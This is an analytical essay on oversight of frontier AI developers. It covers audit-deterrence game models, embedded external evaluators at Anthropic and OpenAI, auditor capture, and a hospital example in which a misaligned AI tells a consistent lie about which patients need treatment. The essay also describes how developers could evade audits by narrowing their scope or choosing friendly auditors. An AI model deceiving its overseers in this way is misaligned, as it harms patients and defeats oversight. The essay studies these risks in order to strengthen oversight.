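Developers respond to the audit rate they expect, which may differ from the announced one. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that is unsure whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. The firm is either committed to obeying the rules or breaks them when it benefits from doing so. The inspector is either constrained and audits at a low fixed rate, or functioning and can audit more often with more effort. The firm and the inspector both see whether an audit takes place,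 and a detected violation ends the relationship.

In one of Lukyanov's examples, a constrained inspector audits 2 per cent of the time and a functioning one can audit up to 80 per cent of the time. An audit detects 90 per cent of violations. The two types of inspector are equally likely at the start, and 5 per cent of firms are committed. The table shows what can be learned from one observation if the functioning inspector audits at its maximum rate and every uncommitted firm breaks the rules.

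| Observation | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Chance that the firm is committed | Expected chance of an audit next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| No audit | 83% | 5% | 15% |
| Clean audit | 2% | 34% | 78% |

A missing audit is evidence only about the inspector, since the firm's conduct didn't affect whether an audit took place. A clean audit shows that the inspector can act and also makes it more plausible that the firm obeyed.

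With Lukyanov's payoffs, a firm that cared only about the present would break the rules once the chance of an audit fell below 22 per cent, and a single missed audit would be enough to cause this. Firms that value the future comply for longer, because detection would end the relationship. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads every uncommitted firm to break the rules, even while a functioning inspector is doing all it can. He calls this a capacity trap. A run of 61 missed audits is always enough if a payoff next period counts half as much as one today, and a run of 575 is always enough if it counts nine-tenths as much. These are upper limits from the proof, not forecasts, and he doesn't claim that the trap is likely.

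An inspectorate should publish its clean audits as well as those that find violations, because clean audits can end the trap. It may also do better to guarantee a minimum number of audits than to aim for a high peak. If the constrained inspector audited 12 per cent of the time and the functioning one 70 per cent, the average would still be 41 per cent. After one missed audit, the firm would expect a 27 per cent chance of an audit next time, which is above the 22 per cent needed for deterrence.

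### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to non-public information check leading developers' safety and security claims. It describes four assurance levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception at the highest. The paper recommends the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two aren't yet feasible.

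In the audit calculation, the levels differ in how likely they are to expose an opportunist. An opportunist can shape the information it hands over, so a first-level audit may expose it too rarely to deter it, however often audits occur. Deeper access mainly lowers the opportunist's payoff, although the cautious type also gives up staff time and some secrecy.

Their proposals for adoption raise the value of trust instead. Governments would require audits from companies that sell to them, and would specify which AI risks insurance covers. These measures give developers a reason to volunteer, but also give opportunists more to gain by passing. If the value of trust rose from 4 to 10 in the example and the fine stayed at 6, the overseer would have to audit more than 50 per cent of the time, up from 20. Rewards for passing should therefore grow no faster than the audits improve.

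Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, since AI systems can change within days. That would help with developers that change type after passing an audit. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

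In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access would expose more than the usual tests of a finished model, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier in development and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

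Nobody fines a company for what these evaluators find. If an exposed opportunist loses only the trust worth 4, it expects 2 − 4x from imitation, where x is the chance of exposure. To deter imitation, evaluators then have to expose it more than half of the time instead of a fifth, so the terms of their access matter a great deal. Lawsuits or new rules that followed a bad report would lower the required rate.

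Anthropic announced in October that it had begun granting employee-level access to its models, starting with six METR staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels, and that those at the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

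Some evidence suggests that this kind of access produces findings a company might not volunteer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a broader right than in the October terms, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right.

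OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and doesn't allow it to publish results on models used only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. The team can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

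Limiting the scope of an evaluation helps an opportunist more than it helps a cautious developer. Suppose a developer's work has ten parts, an opportunist is hiding a problem in one of them, and evaluators see six parts and notice three-quarters of the problems in those six. If the evaluators choose the six at random, the chance of exposure is 45 per cent, just too low to deter imitation without a fine. An opportunist who is allowed to choose them will leave out the part with the problem, which reduces the chance to zero.

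Some of OpenAI's terms reduce this danger. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. Readers can then draw conclusions from these refusals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet the September promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

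OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, which lowers the chance of exposure.

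The narrower terms are only weak evidence that OpenAI is the opportunist. California sued the company in November over safety incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a company of any type has reason to control what its employees tell outsiders when it faces a lawsuit. Admitting evaluators at all is even weaker evidence of a company's type, since six companies have signed a White House accord that encourages it. The terms would be better evidence if OpenAI kept them narrow after the pilots ended.

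### Limiting what an AI is told

Sometimes the overseer has to act before it knows the type. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that wants an AI's advice but doesn't know whether the AI is aligned or wants to do harm. The hospital can choose how much to tell the AI about the patients.

In the paper's example, a risky treatment would help 40 per cent of patients. The hospital gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. Without advice, it treats nobody, since most patients wouldn't benefit.

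Now the hospital gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how each group responds to treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gets 0.4 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI could claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

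A less informative attribute limits the damage. Suppose the attribute picks out just under 20 per cent of patients. To get the hospital to treat the rest, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40 per cent of all patients, which the hospital would know was false. So the AI can mislead the hospital only about the small group.

| What the AI is told | Payoff at best, with an aligned AI | Payoff at worst, with a misaligned AI | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
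|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| An attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| An attribute that picks out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

If the chance of misalignment is 0.4, for example, the middle option has an expected payoff of 0.04, while giving the AI the fullest information has an expected payoff of 0. A hospital that looked only at the best case might still be tempted to give the fullest information. Repeated tests of the kind described earlier could lower the chance of misalignment and justify telling the AI more.

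The last column shows the best and worst cases as certain to follow from the AI's type. In practice the attribute may predict little, in which case even an honest AI would help little. The hospital must also know the 40 per cent figure reliably, because it uses that figure to rule out the larger lie. If an overseer has no such data, a misaligned AI can claim almost anything.

### Captured auditors, prepared developers and small teams

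An auditor may go easy on a company that pays it. Anthropic funds the work of one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Goodfire, whose assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and looks to him like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire rejected a buyout offer from OpenAI, which suggests it values its independence.

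If capture were equally likely for every developer, an overseer could make up for it with more audits. With the fine of 6, auditing every delay would deter opportunists even if three in four auditors were captured. But an opportunist has more reason than a cautious developer to look for a friendly auditor. If it finds one nine times in ten, its chance of exposure is at most 10 per cent, and imitating a cautious developer becomes worthwhile again. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require standard terms that stop companies from shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors under government-approved standards. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

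Developers can also prepare for an audit whose criteria they know. This does no harm if the only way to meet a criterion is to do what the overseer wanted. An opportunist that secures its model weights to pass the audit has still made them safer. The danger comes from criteria that a company can satisfy only on paper, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and change the scope as they learn more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. In the example, an opportunist loses nothing from exposure if it is still trusted afterwards and pays no fine.

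Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but a weaker objection to audits as a deterrent, because evaluators who choose at random what to examine don't have to read everything. If exposure lowered an opportunist's payoff by 100, a 2 per cent chance of exposure would cancel the gain of 2 from imitation. The six evaluators at Anthropic can't impose a loss that large, so unless a law or a court does, they need a much better chance of finding the problem.
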